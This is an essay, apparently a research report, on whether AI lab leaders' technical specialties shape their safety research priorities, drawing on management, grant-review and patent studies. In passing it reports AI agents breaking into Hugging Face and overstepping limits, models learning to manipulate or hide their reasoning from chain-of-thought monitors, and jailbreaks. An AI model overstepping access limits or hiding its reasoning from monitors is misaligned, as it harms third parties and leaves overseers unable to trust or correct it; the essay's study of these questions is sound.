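# How a research leader's technical background shapes a lab's safety priorities

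## Who decides what safety research an AI lab does?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all do some of this research, but they emphasize different methods. Their chief scientists and heads of research also have different technical backgrounds. These differences may be connected, but nobody appears to have tested this directly for AI labs.

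After training a model to behave well, developers want to know whether they succeeded, including in situations the training never covered. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's "primary bet" on this problem has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic has placed more hope in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside its network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that the founders made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction". He also set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

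This is a difference of emphasis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the method as a complement to mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic researchers have argued for it too. Pachocki, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind are among the co-authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which calls for more work on the method. A leader's essay also shows what the leader stresses, which may not be what most of the staff work on.

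Still, Pachocki's earlier work is related to chain-of-thought monitoring. In 2023 he worked on RLSlow, the OpenAI project whose results convinced the company that it could scale up reasoning models, and those models write the text that this monitoring examines. Amodei's earlier work is less closely related to interpretability, which was the specialty of his co-founder Chris Olah. Before Anthropic, Amodei led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-invented a training method based on human ratings.

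### A weak claim and a strong one

Suppose you could measure a lab's safety portfolio, the mix of safety approaches it works on, by the share of safety staff or computing power each approach gets. The weak claim is that a research leader's technical background changes those shares, so a lab led by someone from interpretability would do more interpretability than the same lab led by someone from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The strong claim is that background predicts which approach gets the largest share, so anyone who knew a new chief scientist's former field could name the lab's main safety approach in advance.

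The strong claim is easier to refute. A handful of labs whose main safety approach lies outside their leader's earlier work would disprove it as a general rule, as would leaders with similar backgrounds who chose different approaches. The claim also has to predict a lab's approach better than simply guessing the most common one. If nearly every lab relies on the same kind of training, someone could often guess correctly without knowing anything about the leaders.

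The weak claim compares a lab with the same lab under another leader, which nobody can observe. The closest available comparison is one lab before and after its leader changes. If the new leader comes from a different specialty and the share of research in each area stays the same, or changes only as it does at rival labs, that is evidence against the claim. A shift in the expected direction supports the claim but doesn't settle it. The lab may have chosen that leader because it already wanted that kind of research, in which case the leader's background would be a result of the lab's priorities.

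"Background" should mean the papers, thesis and projects a person had behind them when they took the post, rather than their degrees, which can mislead. An observer who counts both can choose whichever fits the lab's priorities. Amodei's doctorate in biophysics, for example, would fit an interest in interpretability, which his essay compares to an MRI scan. His work in the years before Anthropic was on language models and human ratings, which suggests a different research direction.

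Work also has to predate a leader's appointment to count as background. Pachocki had been chief scientist for more than a year when he co-authored *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 tests of chain-of-thought monitoring. Because that paper shows what he did with the job, counting it as background would guarantee a match between his background and the lab's priorities. RLSlow does count, because it came before he took the job.

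### The approaches on offer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate scoring model to predict those choices, then adjust the main model until its answers score well. Labs now often have an AI do the judging by checking behaviour against a written specification or "constitution". Pachocki considers this kind of training very effective on average but brittle in situations it did not cover. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they kept to a limit on manipulating people but overstepped other limits.

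RLHF needs raters who can tell good work from bad. In its original plan for "superalignment", its programme for controlling AI much smarter than people, OpenAI warned that humans will not be able to supervise such systems reliably (text reproduced by Longterm Wiki). Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, for instance by having one AI point out flaws in another's work. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

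Mechanistic interpretability works from the numbers inside the network. According to Amodei, most single neurons in a language model respond to a mix of concepts, so Anthropic's researchers used a signal-processing technique called the sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept. They found more than 30 million of these "features" in one mid-sized model, and have since traced some of the paths between them. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin.

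Chain-of-thought monitoring works on reasoning that is already in ordinary language, so it needs no such decoding. A monitor, usually another model, reads the reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. If developers penalize such signs during training, the model may learn to leave them out, so OpenAI tries to reward only results. In OpenAI's tests across 24 environments, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Nine months later, Pachocki reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on the method. Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down.

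Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as skill at breaking into computers or a readiness to deceive, but they don't remove the danger. Researchers can also use a test to grade other safety methods. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

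Robustness is a model's ability to withstand attack. The typical attack is a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks the model into giving help its developers trained it to refuse. Developers can put filters around a model, but there are very many possible tricks, and for now the only way to discover one is to try it. Robustness researchers therefore spend much of their time attacking models and then training them to resist the attacks that worked.

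All of these approaches take a powerful model more or less as given and then correct, inspect or guard it. Some researchers would prefer a system designed to be safe from the start, such as one that estimates what is true about the world and has no goals of its own. This option is harder for a lab to pursue alongside the others because it requires a new research programme, whereas a lab can add an interpretability team to an existing one.

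### Chief executives, scientists, research heads and safety leads

Labs divide control over safety research among four positions, and the division varies from lab to lab. The chief executive controls the budget, answers to the board and investors, and usually has a large say in who fills the other three positions. The chief scientist sets the technical direction. The head of research runs the teams and allocates staff and computing resources among them. The safety lead directs the safety teams within limits the other three set.

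OpenAI splits the top research job between Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer (OpenAI's title for its head of research). Pachocki has publicly set out where the company's research is going and what it is betting on. Chen's role looks more like allocating resources. According to the description of Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he helps decide which ideas get computing power in a lab of about 500 people and has to rank some 300 research projects. The two roles aren't clearly separated, though. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the investment firm a16z, the two men discussed together how they prioritise computing power and whom they hire.

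Not knowing who decides makes either claim harder to test. If OpenAI's portfolio resembles Pachocki's earlier work and not Chen's, whether that supports the claim depends on who chose the portfolio, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Anthropic presents a similar difficulty because its chief executive announced its interpretability target, but a co-founder brought the specialty. The fair procedure is to decide which post should count before looking for a match.

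### What a leader can actually do

A leader's past work can influence a lab only through decisions the leader gets to make. The broadest of these is the research roadmap. For example, according to Pachocki, OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but has chosen not to prioritise that because AI that improves AI and automated research on alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing) seem more urgent. A roadmap can also shape safety work through decisions that look like product design. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up in training. Without that decision, chain-of-thought monitoring would have been much riskier to rely on.

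It is debatable how much control a leader has over such choices. In a commentary that shares the title of Pachocki's essay, *An Alien Mind*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the mathematics example as proof that labs can steer their research, but thinks competition pushes them towards AI that improves itself. If he is right about competition, a different chief scientist would have drawn up much the same roadmap.

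Allocating computing power is the most measurable way to influence a lab's safety research. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to superalignment and gave itself four years to solve the problem. The share of computing power that a lab gives to safety would be very good evidence of its priorities if labs routinely published it. A pledge is weaker evidence than a record of what a team received.

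Leaders also create, move and close teams. In July 2026 Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a report in Wired, adds that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would fill in. Heidecke's work had covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. OpenAI had also dissolved its superalignment team into its wider research in May 2024, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2024). A safety lead's background may count for little when someone more senior can reorganise the teams.

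Hiring also shapes a lab's research, though more slowly. Amodei used his essay to advertise jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, and he urged neuroscientists in particular to consider the field. If a chief executive's enthusiasm brings in twenty interpretability researchers, they will keep proposing interpretability projects even if the enthusiasm fades. This is probably how a leader's research preferences could continue to influence a lab after the leader has left.

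Finally, leaders can shape safety research by controlling what gets published, though labs disclose little about how they approve their own staff's papers. The terms for outsiders are clearer. In November 2026 OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that they publish independently but that the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a lab applies similar limits to staff papers, a count of its publications would partly reflect what its leaders are willing to release, not just what its researchers study.

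### The people a leader cannot easily replace

Research leaders may have less power than all this suggests. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary from early 2025, argues that much of the power in AI labs lies with the technical staff, because so few people can do the work. Its author, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and reports pay of $5 million or more a year for the standouts. The best example of staff power is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned after staff threatened to leave en masse.

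The argument relies on private conversations and on a guess about numbers that the author admits had already grown. Its main example was also a revolt over who should run the company, not which safety method to fund. But the mechanism is plausible for research topics too. A sought-after interpretability researcher who would rather not work on RLHF can join a rival, and Chen's interviewers described a lab whose staff were constantly being recruited by competitors. A leader may therefore fund a line of work mainly to keep the people who do it. The portfolio would then follow the staff's specialties, and would match the leader's only to the extent that the leader had attracted people with similar ones.

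Brookings acknowledges that this power is limited. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the leaders control those budgets. Some researchers have resigned after finding that they could not change their company's direction, and others have replaced them, often with similar ideas.

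## Do specialists see problems through their own specialty?

A research leader's background can affect a lab only if it first affects the leader's judgment. There are no direct tests on the heads of AI labs, so the best evidence comes from studies of company managers, which began in the 1950s, and more recent studies of scientists who review grant applications. Specialists often judge their own field differently from outsiders, though not always more favourably.

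### Managers and the problems they name

In a classic 1958 study, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon asked 23 middle managers to read a detailed case about a steel company and name the problem a new company president should deal with first. According to O'Reilly's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a book chapter on selective perception, six of the managers worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other functions. Of the sales managers, 83% put sales first, compared with 29% of the other managers.

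Those percentages represent only five of the six sales managers and five of the other seventeen. If one sales manager had answered differently, the 83% would have been 67%. The sales managers were also still working in sales, where they heard about sales problems every day and might have gained if the company spent more on sales. Their answers could therefore reflect their current jobs rather than their training. A chief scientist may have left a specialty years ago, and we can't tell from this study how much of the effect would remain.

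Walsh (1988) repeated and extended the study with a better measure of experience, covering each manager's entire work history. Walsh also recorded the beliefs the managers used to interpret business problems, then gave them a loosely defined problem. The managers processed information less narrowly than Dearborn and Simon's result had led people to expect.

*Functional Background as a Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995) also found mixed evidence, this time among top executives in real organisations. An executive's work experience had no effect on which changes they noticed outside the organisation, but it did affect which changes they noticed in the organisation's own effectiveness. If AI labs are similar, two chief scientists from different fields would both notice that a rival had released a stronger model, but they might disagree about which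 of their own safety methods was getting worse.

Dearborn and Simon found that managers saw problems through their own specialty, but Walsh did not find this. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated both studies in *The selective perception of managers revisited* and traced the disagreement to the procedures. Managers saw a broader range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. A sales manager who puts sales first may therefore be well aware of the trouble in production, but have been allowed only one answer.

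Research leaders have to do both tasks. They list safety approaches worth some work, which is like naming many problems, and they choose a "primary bet", as Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring, which is like naming one. If the managers are a good guide, a leader's background should influence which approach a lab puts first more than which approaches it pursues at all. That would support the strong claim, which is about the largest share. But this is an extrapolation from managers reading business cases, who had no staff to consult and no money to spend.

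Beyer and colleagues also found that the links between areas of experience and the problems managers perceived were mostly negative. They concluded that experience can produce "selective imperception", making people overlook some things as well as notice others. For a safety portfolio, what a leader overlooks would then matter as much as what they favour. A leader from interpretability might fund no more interpretability than anyone else would, but neglect robustness because the problems it addresses don't come to mind. Comparing a lab's biggest programme with its leader's old papers would not reveal this neglect.

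It is unclear how experience produces these effects. Walsh and others had theorised that it changes a manager's beliefs about business, which direct the manager's attention. In the replication, those beliefs did not explain the link between experience and perception.

### Knowledge or favouritism?

Grant reviewers are a closer comparison than sales managers, since they are scientists deciding which research deserves funding. They might favour their own field because they know it better and recognise good work that others miss, or because they want it to get more money. The economist Danielle Li worked out a way to tell these reasons apart using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

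In Li's model, a reviewer advises a committee that could get a value U by spending the money elsewhere. An impartial reviewer recommends an application if its expected quality is above U. A reviewer who gets a personal benefit, B, from seeing related work funded recommends a related application if its expected quality is above U − B. Suppose U is 7 and B is 1. The reviewer then recommends applications in their own area if their expected quality is above 6, but requires more than 7 from all others.

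Knowing an area lets a reviewer judge quality more accurately, which helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, whereas bias toward the area helps both. Bias can also be negative, if the reviewer sees the applicants as competitors. If you know how good the applications really were, you can separate the effects of knowledge and bias by checking whether weak applications benefit from a reviewer in their own area.

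The quality of grant applications is hard to measure because most applicants don't get the money. But researchers often apply to the NIH with nearly finished work, which they publish whether or not they get the grant. In the working paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) matched the titles of applications to papers that the same applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them. Li then used citations to those papers to measure the quality of both rejected and successful applications.

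Li had data on almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused relatedness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers at a meeting but by different numbers of "permanent" members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary reviewers, though the two groups have similar scientific qualifications.

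Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. Some of this was favouritism. Li quotes a reviewer who, in a guide for applicants, described thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". But reviewers were also better at telling good work from bad in their own area. Li estimated that the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3% if committees had treated these applicants as unrelated. The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise are at least as large as the harm from bias.

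A lab that does a lot of research in its leader's specialty may therefore be using the leader's knowledge well. An interpretability researcher in charge of a budget can probably pick better interpretability projects than an outsider, which is a good reason to fund more of them. The NIH committees also limited the damage one reviewer could do. In Li's model, a committee that knows a reviewer is too biased will ignore their advice on related work. A chief scientist who controls the budget doesn't have to persuade a committee, although the chief executive can still intervene.

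### When specialists are harsher

Other researchers have found the opposite of favouritism. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, including specialists in the disease area and people with no connection to it. Each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them or who else was judging them.

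A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own work. The closest pairings scored about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones on a 10-point scale, or 0.86 points lower after adjusting for some evaluators being more generous than others. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences in the proposals' quality can't explain this.

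Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that evaluators were protecting themselves from competition and found none. Self-protective evaluators would probably have given especially low scores to the very closest proposals, or to ones that were both close and original, but neither pattern appeared. Senior evaluators also behaved much like junior ones. A better explanation for the low scores is that specialists notice more flaws. Anyone can see why a cure would be valuable, but it may take someone in the field to see that the proposed method won't work.

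The effect also appears when reviewers know whose work they are judging. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher scored the applications more harshly, by up to 0.84 points on a 5-point scale. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the reviewers were not randomly assigned and almost all of them were specialists to some degree. But it makes it unlikely that hiding applicants' names caused the harsher scores in the experiment.

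The results can both be right because Li measured closeness to a person, while the other two teams measured closeness to a topic. A citation shows that the reviewer knows and probably values the applicant's work. Li also observed the decisions of committees that had discussed the applications, while the others looked at individual scores. So a specialist could be hard on a typical proposal in their field and still favour the people in it whose work they trust. The favouritism Li found seems more likely inside an AI lab, where leaders know their staff and have often hired them, than among strangers.

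Senior reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' data were also less affected by their own expertise than junior ones, and reviewers' expertise made less difference when the applicant was senior. The researchers suggest that senior reviewers may give more weight to an applicant's track record, but this is a guess because they didn't measure who knew whom. If it's right, it may apply to research leaders, who are senior and mostly judge colleagues whose records they can check.

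Specialists also disagree with one another. When Gallo and colleagues took the top 15% of applications by average score, pairs of reviewers with higher expertise agreed that an application deserved funding only 33% of the time. Pairs with lower expertise agreed about as often, at 35%. The researchers chose the funding threshold, and a different one would have changed these figures. Still, given how often expert reviewers disagree, two chief scientists from the same field probably wouldn't reliably choose the same projects.

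A leader may also reject or ignore an untried safety approach for reasons unrelated to their specialty. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored much lower, even after the researchers controlled for the applicants' records and the proposals' topics. Mild novelty raised scores, and only the most novel fifth or so suffered. Specialists and outsiders marked these proposals down about equally. The researchers couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

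### What AI researchers think about risk

None of these people were judging AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is more relevant because it reports a survey on the dangers of AI, though the survey didn't ask which safety methods to fund. The 111 respondents worked on AI or were studying it at graduate level. Most were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers.

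The groups disagreed most about whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that they do) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. Safety researchers also largely rejected the idea that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, averaging 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry researchers. But all three groups tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

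Many respondents didn't know the ideas behind the worry. Field found that some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the theory that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight was equally unfamiliar to 58%. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

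Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety and to choose it as a career. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also modest, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

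In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI misuse. The warnings had no clearly detectable effect on opinions. Reading a short excerpt is very different from spending years in a field, so this result doesn't refute the idea that training shapes views. But it is evidence against a simple version of that idea, in which sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

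Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. The safety group had at most about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey, so their agreement may reflect that community rather than safety researchers in general. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and Field warns that breakthroughs can change expert opinion quickly.

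A bigger limitation for understanding research leaders is that the survey compared jobs rather than technical specialties, so it can't show whether someone from reinforcement learning sees AI risk differently from someone who studies the insides of networks. Field comes closest to such a comparison with a distinction from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which starts from what very advanced systems might do. The safety researchers surveyed knew more of the theory and slightly less about standard machine learning, which fits that distinction. Leaders who take different approaches might well want different safety research, but respondents didn't have to choose what research to pursue.

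### Choosing a project and choosing a field

A leader who controls a safety portfolio has to decide how much interpretability to do compared with RLHF or robustness. Grant reviewers mostly don't divide resources between fields in this way. At the NIH, each committee covers a particular theme, and officials rank an application against others that went to the same committee. If every member of a neuroscience committee scored neuroscience too generously, the rankings would stay the same and neuroscience would get no more money. Li's results therefore show whom reviewers favour within their committee's area, but not whether they would give that area a larger budget.

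Specialists' harshness toward proposals in their own field has the same limitation. Someone who has spent years on RLHF might reject more RLHF proposals than an outsider would and still believe that RLHF deserves most of the lab's computing power. Or they might know its weaknesses so well that they prefer to prioritize another approach. Their background would then have shifted the portfolio in the opposite direction from the one the weak claim predicts, and an observer looking for a match between background and priorities would conclude that the background had no effect.

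Dearborn and Simon asked which part of the business should come first, which is closer to what a chief scientist decides. That question also has the least evidence behind it, from 23 people who were still working in their specialties. A leader's training seems likely to have some influence on which safety problems they notice, which they rank first and whose work they trust. Nothing here suggests an influence strong enough to predict one person's choice with much confidence.

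Even a strong bias in one person may not change what a lab does. A chief scientist who overlooks robustness may work with a safety lead who has spent a career on it, and either may lose an argument with the chief executive. Reviewers in these studies only had to give a score, whereas a lab's leader has to get hundreds of people to carry out a decision. Finding out whether a leader's specialty still affects what the lab does requires comparing whole organisations under leaders with different backgrounds.

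## Do companies and institutes follow their leader's specialty?

In 1984 Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper echelons theory, which holds that executives interpret events through their own experience and values, so an organisation's choices partly reflect the people who run it. If they were right, a leader's old specialty should influence what the organisation does next.

It is hard to test whether organisations follow their leader's specialty because they choose their leaders, which creates a selection problem. If a company decides to move into medical imaging and hires a chief executive who invented scanners, its imaging patents will probably increase, but they might have increased under anyone willing to carry out the plan.

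Researchers try to avoid selection effects by studying departures the organisation didn't choose. When a chief executive dies or falls seriously ill, the timing is usually unrelated to the company's research plans. If the company then does less work in that person's specialty, the chief executive was probably the reason it had been doing so much. A dismissal can't show this, because the board may have wanted to change direction.

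A leader's sudden death is only partly a natural experiment, because the board still chooses the successor. It is therefore better evidence of the old leader's influence than of the new one's. If nothing changes, the old leader may have had little influence, or the board may have chosen someone very similar.

### Chief executives who were inventors

The most direct evidence is about patents. *Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2018) covers 543 US high-technology companies between 1992 and 2008 and identifies 150 chief executives who held at least one patent in their own name. Of these, 48 held only one, and Steve Jobs held the most, with 222.

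Islam and Zein sorted patents into 430 technology classes. For each class, they recorded whether the chief executive had patented in it before taking the job, then counted the company's new patents. Companies filed about 22% more patents in the classes where their chief executive had this hands-on experience. Excluding classes with no patents, the average was about 2.75 patents per class per year, so the difference is a little over half a patent a year.

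The patents in those classes were also worth about $549,000 more on average, and other inventors were more likely to cite them heavily. If the chief executives had simply been favouring their old fields, the extra patents would probably have been worse than the rest. Islam and Zein think inventors are better at choosing and carrying out projects in areas they know. This fits Li's finding that grant reviewers were better at telling good work from bad in their own area.

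But the 22% figure comes from comparing the different technologies within a company, so selection could explain much of it. Someone who designs chips at a chip company for twenty years, patents a few of them and becomes chief executive will lead a company with many chip patents, but the company had many before the promotion too.

Following one technology at one company over time would largely solve this problem. A person's earlier patents don't change while they are in office, so Islam and Zein could make that comparison only for chief executives who were still inventing. Companies filed more patents in a technology during the years when a chief executive with experience in it was also inventing in it. This is weaker evidence about background, because the inventing happened while the leader was in the job.

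Islam and Zein's best evidence of influence comes from companies whose inventor chief executive left. They started with 372 changes of chief executive and kept the 77 that seemed unrelated to the company's performance or plans. In 15 of those, someone who had never patented anything replaced an inventor. They compared these companies with 26 others of similar size in the same industries, where one non-inventor had replaced another. Over the next few years, the companies that had lost an inventor produced fewer and less important patents than the comparison group.

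Within the companies that lost an inventor, patents fell in the technologies where the departed leader had experience and stayed about the same in the others. General trouble at the company is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have reduced patents of all kinds.

Still, 15 departures is a very small sample, and not all of them were sudden. Islam and Zein included departures that companies had announced at least six months ahead, as well as those caused by health problems. A planned retirement gives a board time to rethink the company's research. A board that replaces an inventor with a non-inventor may also have already decided that the company should invent less. Islam and Zein admit they can't rule this out, but suggest that boards often have no choice because inventors who can run a company are scarce. They point out that such people earn more than other chief executives.

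The departed leaders' own inventions could also explain part of the fall. About half of the inventor chief executives in the full sample kept filing patents while in office. When one of them leaves, the company loses an inventor in that field even if nobody else changes what they work on.

### Do managers have a style of their own?

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, also studied departures that boards hadn't brought about. They reasoned that if each chief executive has a distinctive style, replacing one unexpectedly should change a company's policies more than they change in a normal year, though the direction would depend on the two people involved. They found no unusually large changes, so they doubted that individual leaders matter much.

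An earlier version of the research, which Small (2011) summarized in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. The three researchers found no significant unusual changes in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability after leaders' deaths, health problems and some retirements.

None of those measures records what a company researches. A new chief executive could move money from one technology to another without changing the research budget, and only Islam and Zein's method would detect the shift. So both results could be right. Similarly, the leader of an AI lab could have little influence over how much it spends on safety but a lot over how it divides that spending among approaches such as interpretability and robustness.

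Fee and colleagues did find unusually large policy changes when the departure was not an accident of this kind, and even larger ones when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. They interpret this to mean that leaders do make a difference, but one that the board expected when it hired them. On this view, selection and influence work together, because the board chooses a direction and then hires someone who can carry it out.

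If boards reliably hired specialists in whatever they wanted to do next, a new chief scientist's old papers would be an excellent guide to the lab's safety portfolio. But this would weaken the case that a leader's background changes the portfolio, because the board would have chosen the direction before hiring the leader.

Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers don't carry their styles from one employer to another. If this applied to research, a scientist's work at a previous lab would be of little use in predicting what they would do at the next one. I expect technical knowledge to carry over more than a preference for debt does, but their study can't show whether it does.

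Leaders who come from elsewhere may also struggle to redirect research at first. IBM hired Lou Gerstner from outside when it was close to bankruptcy in the early 1990s, and he moved money from existing businesses into new ones. Stories like this led Kluppel, Anand and Gbedjemaiho, in *Do Outside CEOs Change Firm Strategy More (or Less) Than Inside CEOs?*, to expect outsiders to change a company's research more than insiders do. They tested this on 944 chief executives, 287 of them outsiders, at 580 US companies between 1992 and 2017. For each company, they measured how much the mix of technologies in its patents shifted from year to year, ignoring changes in the total number of patents.

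In their early years, outsiders changed the mix less than insiders did, but after that they behaved much like insiders. Boards often hire outsiders to bring change, so selection alone would probably have produced the opposite result, unless the boards mainly wanted changes in sales or costs. Kluppel and colleagues suggest that new outsiders lack detailed knowledge of the company's research and the power to redirect it. The difference between outsiders and insiders was smaller at companies with centralised research.

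They counted any change of direction, whether or not it was towards the chief executive's own field, so their result shows how quickly new leaders can redirect research, but not in which direction. It is also a reason not to judge a new leader by the first year or two, since many of the patents a company files in that time will come from projects that someone else approved.

### Institutes that hire the scientist and the topic together

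Choosing research topics is a central part of the job for directors of Germany's Max Planck institutes, which do mostly basic research with public money, while chief executives have many other duties. Mayntz (2001) interviewed directors and some staff at 12 of the institutes, in fields ranging from mathematics and gravitational physics to legal history, for *Die Bestimmung von Forschungsthemen in Max-Planck-Instituten im Spannungsfeld wissenschaftlicher und außerwissenschaftlicher Interessen*, a report on how the institutes choose their topics.

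In all 12 institutes, the directors' scientific interests were the most important immediate influence on what they studied. New directors usually arrived with a research programme they had been working on for years. At the institute for biophysical chemistry, several new appointments strengthened the biological side so much that the institute moved into the Max Planck Society's section for biology and medicine. A founding director's vision could outlast the founder, because later directors liked to appeal to it even as they changed the topics.

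The Society knows these interests when it appoints a director, and they may be the reason for the appointment, so a match between a director's past work and the institute's topics is almost guaranteed. But the director also influences the choice of topic before starting work. According to Mayntz, the Society recruits mainly on reputation and availability, and adjusts its plans for the field to suit the person it can get, so a different star candidate would have meant a somewhat different institute.

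Directors can also move away from their specialty. The Society hired one of Mayntz's interviewees as a theoretical physicist, but after he unexpectedly observed a phenomenon he had predicted, his department gradually turned to experiments. A forecast of the department's work based on his earlier papers would have been accurate at first but increasingly inaccurate over time.

The directors' control over individual projects varied. Some set the topics and hired people to work on them, and a few of these even defined the doctoral projects. Others accepted staff proposals that fitted the general theme. Most of this evidence comes from asking directors about their own institutes, and they may overestimate their influence. Mayntz acknowledges that the study gives an insider's view and includes no interviews with the institutes' partners in business or politics.

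### When a leading scientist dies

In a much larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used deaths to measure how far prominent scientists influence the research around them. They identified 452 leading US life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They divided the scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields, based on the content of papers rather than who cited whom, and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

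After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output didn't fall and may have risen slightly. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the dead scientists' own papers, so the loss of those papers doesn't explain the decline among co-authors.

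The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different earlier research. Their work was unusually influential, and the number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the dead scientists had used their control over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. But they were slower to enter when the scientist's close collaborators held positions that controlled funding or publication.

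Selection is less of a worry here than in the studies of companies, because nobody appoints a successor to lead a subfield. A scientist with a long illness might prepare a favoured colleague to take over, but the main results also held for the 185 scientists who died suddenly. It is less clear why the co-authors' research depended on the scientist. They may have followed the scientist's interests and then moved on to their own, or they may have lost the ideas, equipment and contacts that made the work possible.

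The newcomers' behaviour suggests that a leader's background may influence a lab without the leader noticing, because people with other ideas stay away. If a lab is led by an interpretability specialist, someone with an unusual proposal for scalable oversight might take it elsewhere. The leader would never have to reject it, and no record of the lab's decisions would show that the leader's background had made a difference.

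### Milton Shaw and the reactor that was meant to melt

None of this evidence concerns safety research. A closer precedent is a 1960s dispute at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In late 1964 Milton Shaw became head of its reactor development division, which also ran the AEC's safety research. Shaw had been an aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the US Navy's nuclear programme, and had led the team that built a civilian power station at Shippingport from a naval design.

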